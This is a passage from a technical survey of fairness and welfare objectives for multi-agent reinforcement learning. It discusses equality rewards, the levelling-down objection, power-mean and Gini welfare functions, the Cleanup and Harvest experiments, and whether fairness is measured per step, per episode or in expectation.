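Both problems would occur in a grid world if a designer applied the formula at every step. On most steps nobody eats an apple, so both payoffs are zero. If one agent then fines the other under the rules of Cleanup, the payoffs are −1 and −50, and the reward is about 1.96, almost twice the reward for perfect equality. A designer could assign a fixed reward to steps without payoffs or add a constant that keeps all payoffs positive, but the constant determines how strongly the agent avoids inequality. The designer could also compare accumulated payoffs, as Wei and colleagues do when they measure equality.

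### Dependence on scale

Multiplying both agents' payoffs by the same positive number leaves the reward unchanged. This is useful if the unit is arbitrary, like a currency, but the reward then doesn't reflect the absolute size of a gap. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, compares a society where some people are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one where the levels are 20 and 10. He considers the first more unequal because its gap is 1,000 instead of 10. The payoff-ratio reward is 2/3 for both societies.

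Multiplying only one agent's payoffs does affect the reward. Suppose that agent A's payoffs in the running example are ten times as large and agent B's stay the same:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 30 and 3 → 0.18 | 10 and 4 → 0.57 |
| A defects | 40 and 1 → 0.05 | 20 and 2 → 0.18 |

Cooperation is now dominant for A and defection for B, so B exploits A. The same change of scale had the opposite effect with the utilitarian reward. Under the equality reward, A gets 20 units less than it would from mutual cooperation, and B gets only 1 more.

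### The levelling-down objection

An agent rewarded only for equality is the counterpart of what Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls a pure egalitarian, someone who accepts only the principle that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. This principle does not favour a world in which everyone is equally well off over one in which everyone is equally badly off. Preferring the first requires another principle, such as that it is better if people are better off. Parfit calls people who accept both principles pluralist egalitarians.

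He compares three outcomes, each with two halves of a population. Treating each half as one agent gives these scores:

| Outcome | Total | Payoff-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 300 | 1 |
| 199 and 200 | 399 | 0.997 |
| 101 and 200 | 301 | 0.67 |

A pure egalitarian ranks the first outcome highest and a utilitarian ranks it lowest. According to Parfit, most pluralists would place it between the other two. They would accept a tiny inequality in return for a large gain, but not a large inequality in return for a tiny gain. The payoff-ratio reward gives the pure egalitarian's ranking.

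Parfit's levelling-down objection is aimed at anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, including pluralists. Their view implies that removing inequality is always an improvement in one respect. Many people find it absurd that this would be true even if a disaster made the rich as poor as everyone else, or sighted people became blind, and nobody gained.

The payoff-ratio reward can lead an agent to level down, that is, to accept lower payoffs for the sake of equality. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, each agent gets 1 if both defect. If one volunteers, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. Both are better off, but the reward falls from 1 to 0.57, so an equality agent facing a defector also defects, whereas a selfish agent would volunteer. If a game allowed agents to destroy payoffs, an equality agent ahead by 4 to 1 would destroy 3 units of its own. Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out such destruction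 by keeping the guilt coefficient below 1.

Temkin defends the view that equality has value in itself, but only as one ideal among several. He doesn't think it would be better overall to blind everyone for the sake of equality: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Other ideals also have terrible implications if pursued alone. Maximising utility, for example, could require torturing an innocent person to give enough other people a tiny benefit.

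He also challenges the objection's assumption that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. Suppose saints fare equally well in two worlds, but sinners fare much better in one of them. That world is worse for nobody, yet many people would find it less just. Temkin argues that if injustice can make an outcome worse without harming anyone, inequality can too.

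Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory must be plausible about which facts make an outcome better or worse, as well as in its overall verdicts, so egalitarians still have to explain what is good about levelling down. The two philosophers disagree about whether levelling down has any merit, but neither defends treating equality as the only value, which the payoff-ratio reward does.

Parfit describes two ways to avoid the levelling-down objection. The first is to object to the unjust treatment that produces inequality rather than to inequality itself. A reward based only on payoffs can't do this, because payoffs don't show how the inequality arose. The second is to give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off, regardless of how much others have. This gives no reason to level down, because levelling down benefits nobody.

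### Adding a second term

A designer can break the tie between mutual cooperation and mutual defection by combining equality with another objective. Tennant and colleagues did this with their "Virtue-mixed" agent, which also receives a reward for "kindness", meaning a fixed bonus for cooperating. With a weight q on equality (β in the original, but not the guilt coefficient), the reward is

$$M = q\,E_M + (1-q)\,K$$

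Here K is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. When used alone, the kindness reward is 5 for cooperating, but Tennant and colleagues rescaled it here to match the range of the equality reward. They added the two parts because neither determines the other. An agent can end up with an equal or unequal payoff whether it cooperates or defects.

In the running example, the mixed reward is:

| Outcome | Any q | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
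|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent cooperates alone | 1 − 0.6q | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Agent defects alone | 0.4q | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Both defect | q | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Mutual cooperation now earns more than mutual defection at any q below 1. Cooperating is also better against an opponent who moves at random, so early training favours cooperation. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperating is better only if q is below 0.625. The agent with equal weights, q = 0.5, should therefore cooperate with everyone, which allows defectors to exploit it. When q is above 0.625, the agent should defect against defectors but still do best when both cooperate, which seems to combine the advantages of both rewards.

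This middle range was hard to find in the experiments. Tennant and colleagues tested six weights from 0 to 1 against a selfish opponent. The mixed agent stopped letting the opponent exploit it only when q was above about 0.8, and by then it behaved much like a pure equality agent. The order of learning may explain why this result differs from the calculated threshold. The mixed agent learns to cooperate while the opponent is still moving largely at random. By the time the opponent defects consistently, the agent explores less and has fewer chances to discover that defecting would now earn more.

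The kindness bonus also requires a designer to specify which action counts as cooperating. This is easy in a matrix game but harder in a grid world, where the same movement can be part of cooperative or selfish behaviour.

Adding the agent's own payoff instead of a kindness bonus avoids this requirement and breaks the tie. If the reward is the agent's own payoff plus k times the equality reward, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when k is at least 5/3, and it earns 1 more than mutual defection. But against an opponent who moves at random, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating for any k, because both actions produce the same average equality and defecting gives the higher payoff. Two agents with this reward may therefore settle on mutual defection, even though both would receive a higher reward if both cooperated.

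## Welfare functions that combine total and distribution

A welfare function turns individual payoffs into one number for how well the group is doing. It can reflect both the group's total payoff and how evenly that total is shared, whereas the utilitarian reward measures only the total and the equality reward measures only the evenness. To reflect both, it usually gives a unit of payoff more weight when it goes to an agent that has less. This weighting is also one of Parfit's ways to avoid the levelling-down objection.

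### From the sum to the minimum

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use a family of welfare functions that runs from the average payoff to the payoff of the poorest agent. For N agents with positive payoffs x_1 to x_N, the power mean is

$$W_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where p is at most 1. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, so maximising it is the utilitarian objective. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product. Maximising that is the same as maximising the product itself (Nash welfare) or the sum of the logarithms (proportional fairness). As p goes to minus infinity, only the smallest payoff matters, and the objective becomes maximin, or Rawlsian welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls.

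The running example has the following power means:

| Outcome | p = 1 (mean) | p = 0 (geometric mean) | p = −1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One exploits the other | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each agent receives this number as its reward. Cooperating with a cooperator is always better than defecting on one, because 3 is more than any value in the middle row. Against a defector, cooperating is better if p is above 0, which makes cooperation dominant. If p is below 0, defecting is better, and mutual defection becomes a second equilibrium, as in the Stag Hunt. A stronger concern for the poorer agent thus protects an agent from exploitation, but it can also keep two agents stuck in mutual defection.

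Random play early in training favours cooperation at any p. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 0.5 more than defecting, because the value of exploitation contributes equally to the average reward for each action and cancels out. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, inequity-averse agents do not have this early incentive to cooperate.

The same family appears under other names. Network engineers share bandwidth between users with α-fairness, which ranks outcomes the same way as a power mean with p = 1 − α. (This α is not the envy coefficient.) Economists call these constant-elasticity functions and usually write ρ for p.

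The other main family is the generalised Gini welfare function. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by sorting the payoffs from lowest to highest and giving them decreasing weights:

$$G_\omega(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\omega_k\,x_{(k)}, \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots > \omega_N > 0$$

Here x_(1) is the lowest payoff and the weights add up to 1. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also allows equal weights, which give the mean payoff, and zero weights, which can leave only the lowest payoff.

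With two agents, the function equals their mean payoff minus (ω_1 − 1/2) times the gap between their payoffs, where ω_1 is the poorer agent's weight. It therefore resembles inequity aversion, but it starts from the group's mean instead of the agent's own payoff. In the running example, exploitation scores 4 − 3ω_1 and mutual defection scores 2. If ω_1 is above 2/3, exploitation scores less than mutual defection, so mutual defection becomes an equilibrium.

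### Properties that separate the functions

Economists compare welfare functions by stating properties that a good one might have and checking which functions have them. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, presents the main ones. Anonymity means that swapping two agents' payoffs doesn't affect the score. All the functions above have this property, but an agent that gives its own payoff extra weight violates it. The other properties concern four kinds of change:

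- In a Pareto improvement, at least one agent gains and nobody loses.
- In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, a richer agent gives some payoff to a poorer one, and the gap between them shrinks.
- A change of scale multiplies one agent's payoffs by the same positive number in every outcome.
- A change of zero point adds the same number to one agent's payoffs in every outcome.

The table lists how each function responds to them, with the payoff-ratio reward for two agents as a comparison:

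| Function | Pareto improvement | Transfer to a poorer agent | Change of one agent's scale | Change of one agent's zero point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Higher score | Same score | Ranking can change | Same ranking |
| Product | Higher score | Higher score | Same ranking | Ranking can change |
| Minimum | Higher or same score | Higher or same score | Ranking can change | Ranking can change |
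| Generalised Gini | Higher score | Higher score | Ranking can change | Ranking can change |
| Payoff ratio | Score can fall | Higher score | Ranking can change | Ranking can change |

Payoffs of 2 and 6 have the same sum as payoffs of 4 and 4, but their product is 12 instead of 16.

A welfare function is separable if agents whose payoffs are the same in two outcomes don't affect how it ranks those outcomes. The minimum is not separable. In Endriss's example, payoffs of (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) score the same because the poorest agent gets 1 in both. If the first agent receives 10 more in each case, the first outcome scores 7 and the second scores 3. Leximin, a stricter rule, compares the poorest agents first, then the second-poorest if the poorest are tied, and so on. It is separable and always ranks a Pareto improvement higher.

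According to Endriss, the sum is essentially the only anonymous and separable rule that respects Pareto improvements and transfers and is independent of individual zero points. If the rule must instead be independent of individual scales, the product is the only one. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) explains that a weaker requirement, that multiplying everybody's payoffs by the same number should not change the ranking of outcomes, allows the whole power-mean family. Generalised Gini functions are not separable, because an agent's weight depends on its rank. However, adding the same number to everybody's payoffs never changes how these functions rank outcomes, whereas it can change how the product ranks them.

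Independence of scale avoids part of the problem of comparing payoffs between agents. Multiplying agent A's payoffs by ten in the running example multiplies every product by ten, so the best responses stay the same. The same change led A to exploit B under the utilitarian reward, and B to exploit A under the equality reward.

### The product needs a zero point

In return, the product requires a meaningful zero. Adding a constant to all payoffs has these effects:

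| Added to every payoff | T, R, P, S | Both cooperate | One exploits the other | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| −5 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

With the original payoffs, an agent rewarded with the product cooperates with a cooperator and is indifferent against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, but neither agent would lose anything by switching to cooperation. Subtracting 1 from every payoff leaves the exploited agent with a payoff of 0, so the product is 0 however much the exploiter gets. The agent then prefers to defect against a defector, which makes mutual defection a strict equilibrium. Adding 1 instead makes cooperation dominant. In general, adding c to every payoff makes the product for exploitation exceed the product for mutual defection by c.

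When all payoffs are losses, the formula fails because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Mutual defection then gets the highest score in the table. Researchers therefore add a constant to each payoff, large enough to keep all values positive. The larger the constant, the more closely the product's ranking of outcomes matches the sum's.

The product solves one problem with the utilitarian reward. In the earlier game with T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the total was highest when one agent exploited the other. The product is highest for mutual cooperation, at 9, compared with 1 for mutual defection and 0 for exploitation, so the agents no longer have a reason to let one exploit the other.

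### Altruism on a logarithmic scale

Xu and colleagues combined proportional fairness with an adjustable altruism weight. Their agents value the logarithms of payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves:

$$A_i = \log r_i + w \log r_j$$

At w = 1, the agent maximises the logarithm of the product. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if

$$w > \frac{\log(T/R)}{\log(R/S)}$$

and against a defector if

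$$w > \frac{\log(P/S)}{\log(T/P)}$$

These conditions have the same form as those for linear altruism, with ratios in place of differences. The running example has the following thresholds:

| Other agent | Linear altruism | Logarithmic altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Defects | 0.5 | 1 |

Defecting on a cooperator raises the agent's payoff by a third but cuts the other player's by two-thirds. On a logarithmic scale, the other's loss is almost four times the agent's gain, so a low weight on the other's payoff is enough to prevent defection. Cooperating with a defector halves the agent's payoff and doubles the other's. These changes are equally large on this scale, so the agent cooperates only if it values the other's payoff more than its own.

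Xu and colleagues derive only the first threshold, which guarantees that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at any weight below 1. At weights between 0.26 and 0.55, random play early in training favours defection, so two agents with a weight of 0.4 would probably learn to defect. The logarithmic version may therefore need slightly more altruism than the linear one for agents that learn from scratch.

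The thresholds also depend on the zero point. Adding 96 to every payoff raises the first threshold from 0.26 to 0.49, almost the linear value, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line over a range that is narrow relative to the payoffs. Xu and colleagues' formal definition subtracts the lowest payoff in the game before taking logarithms, which in the running example would turn S into 0 and its logarithm into minus infinity. Their analysis leaves out the subtraction and assumes positive payoffs.

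### Learning from the logarithm of a return

Taking the logarithm of each reward would not work in a grid world, where most rewards are 0. Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of each agent's expected return, V_j(s_0), at the start of an episode. No per-step reward adds up to this quantity, so they had to derive a new policy gradient. The derivative of log V is the derivative of V divided by V. In the update rule, an agent's usual advantage therefore gives way to

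$$A_i^F(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}\,\frac{A_j(s_t,a_t)}{V_j(s_0)}$$

where A_j is agent j's advantage, and c_ij is 1 for the agent itself and w for every other agent. If one agent expects a return of 20 and another a return of 5, an extra apple counts four times as much when the second agent eats it. For a poor agent, its own apples matter more than those of richer agents, which gives it a reason to stop cleaning and eat.

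Applying a welfare function to expected returns differs from taking the expected value of welfare. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents exploits the other, so that their payoffs are either 4 and 1 or 1 and 4. Each agent's expected payoff is 2.5, so the minimum of the expected payoffs is 2.5, but the expected minimum is 1 because one agent always receives 1. Kim and colleagues recommend the welfare of expected returns for policies that run many times and expected welfare when a single run matters. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment.

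Before this work, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) trained cooperative agents on welfare functions in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method works with any differentiable welfare function and splits each agent's network into two parts, one for efficiency and one for equity.

### Fair objectives in Cleanup

Xu and colleagues tested their objective on seven agents in the SocialJax version of Cleanup. Each agent had its own neural networks and saw an 11-by-11-cell window. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, to give agents starting near the apples an advantage over those starting near the river. Training lasted 300,000 steps.

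They first compared the two objectives at full altruism, w = 1. With proportional fairness, the group was eating about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven agents got similar amounts. With the utilitarian objective, the total levelled off near 40. Only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient was near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

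They then varied the altruism weight w in the fair objective. The group ate the most apples at w = 0.7. Both the total and equality were worst at w = 1. At w = 0.2, the agents put too little effort into coordinating the cleaning. The Gini coefficient stayed between 0.05 and 0.2 throughout. A second algorithm did best at w = 0.5, but its training was so unstable that the results are hard to interpret.

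A group that eats 120 apples also scores higher on the utilitarian objective than one that eats 40, so the utilitarian agents failed to maximise their own reward. The experiment therefore shows a difference in how well agents learned within a limited time, not that maximising the total leads to fewer apples. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from other agents' rewards, and suspect that a milder form of the same problem explains why the fair objective worked better at 0.7 than at 1. Guo and colleagues' agents did learn to clean in the same environment when rewarded with the total payoff, although these agents shared network weights.

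The unequal division of labour is easier to reproduce. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, four agents learned to play Cleanup using a collective objective, and one monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their algorithms converge, and that the theory behind PPO no longer applies to the better one, which puts the fair advantage into PPO. They also note that apples grew back so quickly that seven agents put little pressure on the supply. They suggest testing scarcer conditions, other environments and stronger algorithms for the utilitarian agents.

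A few months later, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) acted on the last suggestion in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using algorithms in which agents update one after another, each taking account of the updates before it. They compared agents that learned from the total reward with agents that learned from α-fair objectives at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In Commons Harvest, the fair agents seemed to eat slightly more apples than the utilitarian ones and shared them more equally. In Cleanup, they also shared more equally, but their advantage in apples was "minimal". With better learning algorithms, the earlier threefold difference in total had almost disappeared.

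Higher values of α usually produced more equal outcomes, but training became unstable when α exceeded 1. The gradient divides each advantage by the agent's value raised to the power α, so the worst-off agents dominate the update. If one of them explores badly, the whole group's learning signal becomes erratic. Smaller updates partly solve this.

The follow-up also proves that an idealised version of the algorithm never lowers the shared objective and converges to Nash equilibria. These equilibria can still be poor. For example, mutual defection is an equilibrium in the running example when α = 1.5 and no constant is added. The proof assumes positive rewards and agents that observe the whole state. In both papers, the reported spread comes from a moving window along the training curve, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between independent runs.

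### Separate settings for altruism and fairness

In Xu and colleagues' first version, w controls how much an agent cares about others, but the logarithm fixes how much it cares about equality. Wei and colleagues made both adjustable. Their paper carries the header of a 2022 conference, although they posted it online only in July 2026. For two agents, they use a weighted power mean:

$$u_i = \left(a\,r_i^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,r_j^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

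Here a is the weight on the agent's own payoff (α in the original), which corresponds to w = (1 − a)/a, and ρ sets the concern for equality. By the formula, agents ignore inequality at ρ = 1, where the utility is a linear altruistic reward. Wei and colleagues write that they do so at ρ = 0, but the utility there is a weighted geometric mean.

In the Cleanup experiments, they set a to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. The other agent's payoff then has more than twice the weight of the agent's own, with w = 2.33. In the running example, a = 0.3 gives the following utilities:

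| Outcome | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent cooperates alone | 3.1 | 2.74 | 1 |
| Agent defects alone | 1.9 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At ρ = 1, the agent gets a higher reward from being exploited than from mutual cooperation. At ρ = 0.2, mutual cooperation gives it the highest reward, but cooperation is still its dominant strategy, so a selfish partner can exploit it. The agent defects against a defector only when ρ is below about −1.2.

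Wei and colleagues apply the formula to returns rather than single rewards. They handle gains and losses separately, since fractional powers of negative numbers cause problems. As a side effect, the formula favours inequality when both agents lose. With equal weights and ρ = 0.5, losses of 1 and 3 have a utility of −1.87, while losses of 2 each have a utility of −2. This probably mattered little in their experiments, because returns were negative only at the start of training, before the agents learned to stop fining each other.

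They trained pairs of agents in Cleanup for 50,000 episodes, with ten runs per method. In a harder version, the cleaning beam failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. The reward and equality columns refer to the harder version:

| Agents' objective | Both clean, hard version | Both clean, normal version | Group reward per step | Equality |
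|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity-averse | 2 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

In every utilitarian run, one agent cleaned and the other harvested. These pairs cleaned almost as much in total as the pairs with the combined objective but earned 42% less. As in Xu and colleagues' first experiment, the utilitarian agents missed an outcome that would have given them a higher reward. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fairness, because the combined objective weighted the other agent's payoff more than twice as heavily as the utilitarian objective did.

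To separate the effects of altruism and fairness, Wei and colleagues varied one setting at a time in Cleanup. With the fairness parameter ρ fixed at 0.6, the two agents cleaned more and divided the work more evenly as the weight on their own payoff fell from 0.9. When that weight became very small, however, they divided both the work and the apples very unequally. With the weight fixed at 0.3, lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 had no significant effect on how much the agents cleaned, but they shared both the cleaning and the apples more equally.

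In Harvest, altruism was more important. Pairs that put a high weight on their own payoff did well at first and then got worse as they learned to overharvest, but giving more weight to the partner's payoff prevented this. In groups of five, changing ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and even ρ = −10 only partly prevented the decline. Equality was high under every objective, so a preference for it gave the agents little reason to change. Wei and colleagues used a single random seed for their main comparison of methods in Harvest, so those results are less certain than the ones from Cleanup. They also note that their agents rarely punish free-riders, although punishment helps people sustain cooperation.

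### Choosing among welfare functions

Researchers can also use welfare functions to choose between agents already trained on other rewards. Mohamed and colleagues compared two ways of selecting the best reward and settings in each game. In Cleanup with five agents, selecting for the highest total gave 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65, while selecting for the highest Nash welfare gave 1,353 apples, about 4% fewer, and a Nash welfare of 270. Their Nash welfare score is on the scale of an average payoff, and 1,353 apples come to 271 per agent, so a score of 270 means that these agents split the apples almost equally.

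It worked less well in Commons Harvest, where the settings with the highest Nash welfare made some groups more equal by reducing their output to the level of selfish agents. Nash welfare, the product of the agents' payoffs, never rises when a change only lowers payoffs, but it can be higher for a smaller, more equal harvest than for a larger one if the poorest agents gain.

Mohamed and colleagues added 5 to each agent's return before calculating Nash welfare. This weakens its protection for the poorest, because an agent with nothing contributes a factor of 5 instead of 0. When they used Nash welfare to choose the settings for one reward in Cleanup, one agent still got no apples. They therefore also report the total and the lowest return.

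Designers may not know which value of p they want, and Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can lead to very different policies. In the running example, the best response to a defector changes at p = 0. They propose a portfolio of policies that contains a good one for every p. The algorithm starts with a very low p, finds the best policy for it, and searches for the highest p at which that policy still achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score. It then repeats this from there until it reaches p = 1. The number of policies needed grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, not with the number of people affected.

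In a health programme that could contact only some of its participants, three policies were enough to guarantee at least 60% of the best score at any p. Staff could then compare each policy's effects on different age and education groups. One decision-maker controls the policy in this setting, whereas independent agents in a social dilemma would also have to reach the chosen outcome by learning, which is harder when p is low.

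## Measuring fairness at each step or over a whole history

The total of all agents' payoffs is the same whether it is added up round by round or agent by agent. Ratios, logarithms and minimums do not work this way, so a designer who uses one of them has to decide whether to apply it to the payoffs in each round or to each agent's total over the whole history.

Let W be any such measure, r_j^t agent j's payoff at step t, and R_j its return. There are three main versions:

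- Step fairness applies W to the payoffs of each step and adds up the results: $\sum_t W(r_1^t,\dots,r_n^t)$.
- Episode fairness applies W to the returns of each episode and averages the results over episodes: $\mathbb{E}[W(R_1,\dots,R_n)]$.
- Expected fairness averages each agent's return over episodes first and then applies W: $W(\mathbb{E}[R_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[R_n])$.

Tennant and colleagues' equality reward is a form of step fairness. Xu and colleagues use expected fairness, taking the logarithms of expected returns.

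### Taking turns

Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the running example. The table scores their behaviour with the payoff ratio, and the step scores are averages per round:

| Behaviour | Returns | Step | Episode | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 30 and 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 25 and 25 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 20 and 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
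| One exploits the other throughout | 40 and 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A coin flip decides who exploits throughout | 40 and 10, or 10 and 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Agents that take turns average 2.5 per round, while agents that both defect get 2. Step fairness still scores mutual defection higher, even though it leaves both agents worse off.

Comparing returns removes the penalty for taking turns, but the payoff ratio still scores turn-taking no higher than mutual defection. Welfare functions such as the minimum and the product of the returns do score it higher. The minimum is 25 with turn-taking and 20 with mutual defection, and the product is 625 instead of 400. These functions lose this advantage when they are applied to each round separately, because the minimum is then 1 for turn-taking and 2 for mutual defection, and the product is 4 for both.

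In the earlier game with T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the best equal outcome comes from taking turns exploiting each other, which gives each agent an average of 3.5 per round. The step-by-step product is 0 whenever one agent exploits the other, so it rules out turn-taking as well as one-sided exploitation. The product of the two agents' total returns over ten rounds is higher for turn-taking (1,225) than for steady cooperation (900).

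The fading traces of Hughes and colleagues and the return-based utility of Wei and colleagues avoid step-by-step comparisons in grid worlds.

### Fairness along the way

Episode fairness does not depend on the order of events within an episode. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) shows why this order can matter by comparing two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. In the first, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in the next two. In the second, each country gets 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B receives none for the first two months.

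They therefore let the designer choose to assess fairness only at the end, at regular intervals, after every step, or after certain events, such as every millionth dose. In their examples, each assessment covers everything the parties have received so far, so assessing fairness after every step differs from step fairness. If the agents in the running example swap roles every round, the ratio for their running totals is 0.4 after the first round, 1 after the second and 0.8 after the third, and it averages 0.89 over ten rounds. If one agent instead exploits the other for five rounds before they swap, the average is only 0.61, although the returns are the same.

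A series of such scores doesn't show who was behind at each point. Alamdari and colleagues instead suggest adding up how far each party was above or below the average at every assessment, so that being ahead at one time can make up for being behind at another. With monthly assessments, A finishes the first vaccine plan at +40,000 and B at −40,000, because B catches up but never gets ahead.

Using running totals also changes the incentives in a social dilemma. Suppose agent A exploited agent B in the first round, so A has 4 and B has 1. The totals and payoff ratios after the second round are:

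| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 7 and 4 → 0.73 | 5 and 5 → 1 |
| A defects | 8 and 2 → 0.4 | 6 and 3 → 0.67 |

If both agents maximise this ratio in the second round, cooperation is dominant for A and defection is dominant for B. B therefore exploits A in return, which makes the totals equal again, and the agents are back at the original coordination problem. With step fairness, the first round would not affect the second.

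### Fair chances and fair results

Episode fairness and expected fairness can differ when chance decides who benefits. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares a policy that gives everything to one of two users at random with a policy that gives both slightly less than half. If the payoffs are 1 and 0 under the first policy and 0.49 each under the second, each user expects 0.5 from the first policy, so it has the higher expected fairness, with a geometric mean of 0.5 instead of 0.49. But under the first policy, the geometric mean of the payoffs users receive is 0 in every episode.

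Fan and colleagues use episode fairness because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs. By Jensen's inequality, episode fairness is never higher than expected fairness when the welfare function is concave, as the geometric mean and the minimum are.

A random choice can still be fairer than a fixed one. The economist Peter Diamond made this point in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities. Suppose only one of two people can have some good, and it would be equally valuable to either. The independence axiom then implies that giving it to the first person outright is as good as flipping a coin. Diamond thought the coin flip was better, because it gives the second person a chance.

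The next table applies the sum and both versions of the minimum to a prize of 10 points:

| Who gets 10 points | Expected total | Episode fairness (minimum) | Expected fairness (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, for certain | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B, by coin flip | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both or neither, by coin flip | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Expected fairness is higher when a coin flip decides who gets the prize than when A gets it outright. This matches Diamond's view that the flip is better, and so violates independence. Episode fairness is compatible with independence but violates Harsanyi's other assumption, that the observer is indifferent whenever every individual is. A and B each have a 50% chance of 10 points in both coin flips, but episode fairness is higher when they win or lose together. The total satisfies both assumptions and is the same in all three rows. By Harsanyi's theorem, a designer who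 wants something other than a weighted sum of individual utilities has to give up one of these assumptions.

### What the agent has to remember

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current state contains everything an agent needs to choose well. With episode fairness, the best action can also depend on who has received what so far. In their 2026 paper, Siddique and colleagues give an example in which two users have received 10 and 0, and the agent can now add either 0 and 10 or 5 and 5. They score the results with a generalised Gini function that gives the poorer user a weight of 0.8 and the richer one 0.2:

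| Final payoffs | Score of the final payoffs alone | Score of the totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 7 |

An agent that considers only future payoffs picks the equal split, which leaves the users with totals of 15 and 5, while an agent that also counts past payoffs leaves both with 10.

Forgetting who has already been rewarded can do more harm as the number of users grows. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives 1 to everybody except one user of its choice. If it remembers who received the first reward, it leaves that user out, so everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. If it doesn't remember, it has a 1/n chance of leaving out the right user. Otherwise, somebody gets nothing and the geometric mean is 0. With ten users, the geometric mean is 1 with memory and averages 0.1 without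 it.

Expected fairness can be maximized without this memory. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, proved that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and may choose actions at random. Expected returns depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a random policy without memory can reproduce those frequencies. In the example with n users, leaving out a random user gives everyone an expected return of 1, so this policy scores 1 on expected fairness, but it scores 1/n on episode fairness.

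Learning is still harder than with a sum. Q-learning relies on the Bellman principle that the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from any later state. Fair plans can violate this principle. A plan to give 10 to one user and then 10 to the other is perfectly fair at the outset, but halfway through, the remaining payoffs of 0 and 10 look less fair than 5 and 5. The 2020 paper shows that this problem disappears for average rewards over an unlimited time if the agent can always get back to the states that matter, because the starting point then does not affect the average.

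### Learning a separate value for each user

Most of the algorithms come from work on systems that serve several users, such as a traffic-light controller that serves drivers on four roads. The controller has no payoff of its own, so these experiments do not test whether agents can overcome a social dilemma.

The 2020 paper adapts a deep Q-network, which normally estimates one number per action, to estimate a separate return for each user. The target for these estimates is

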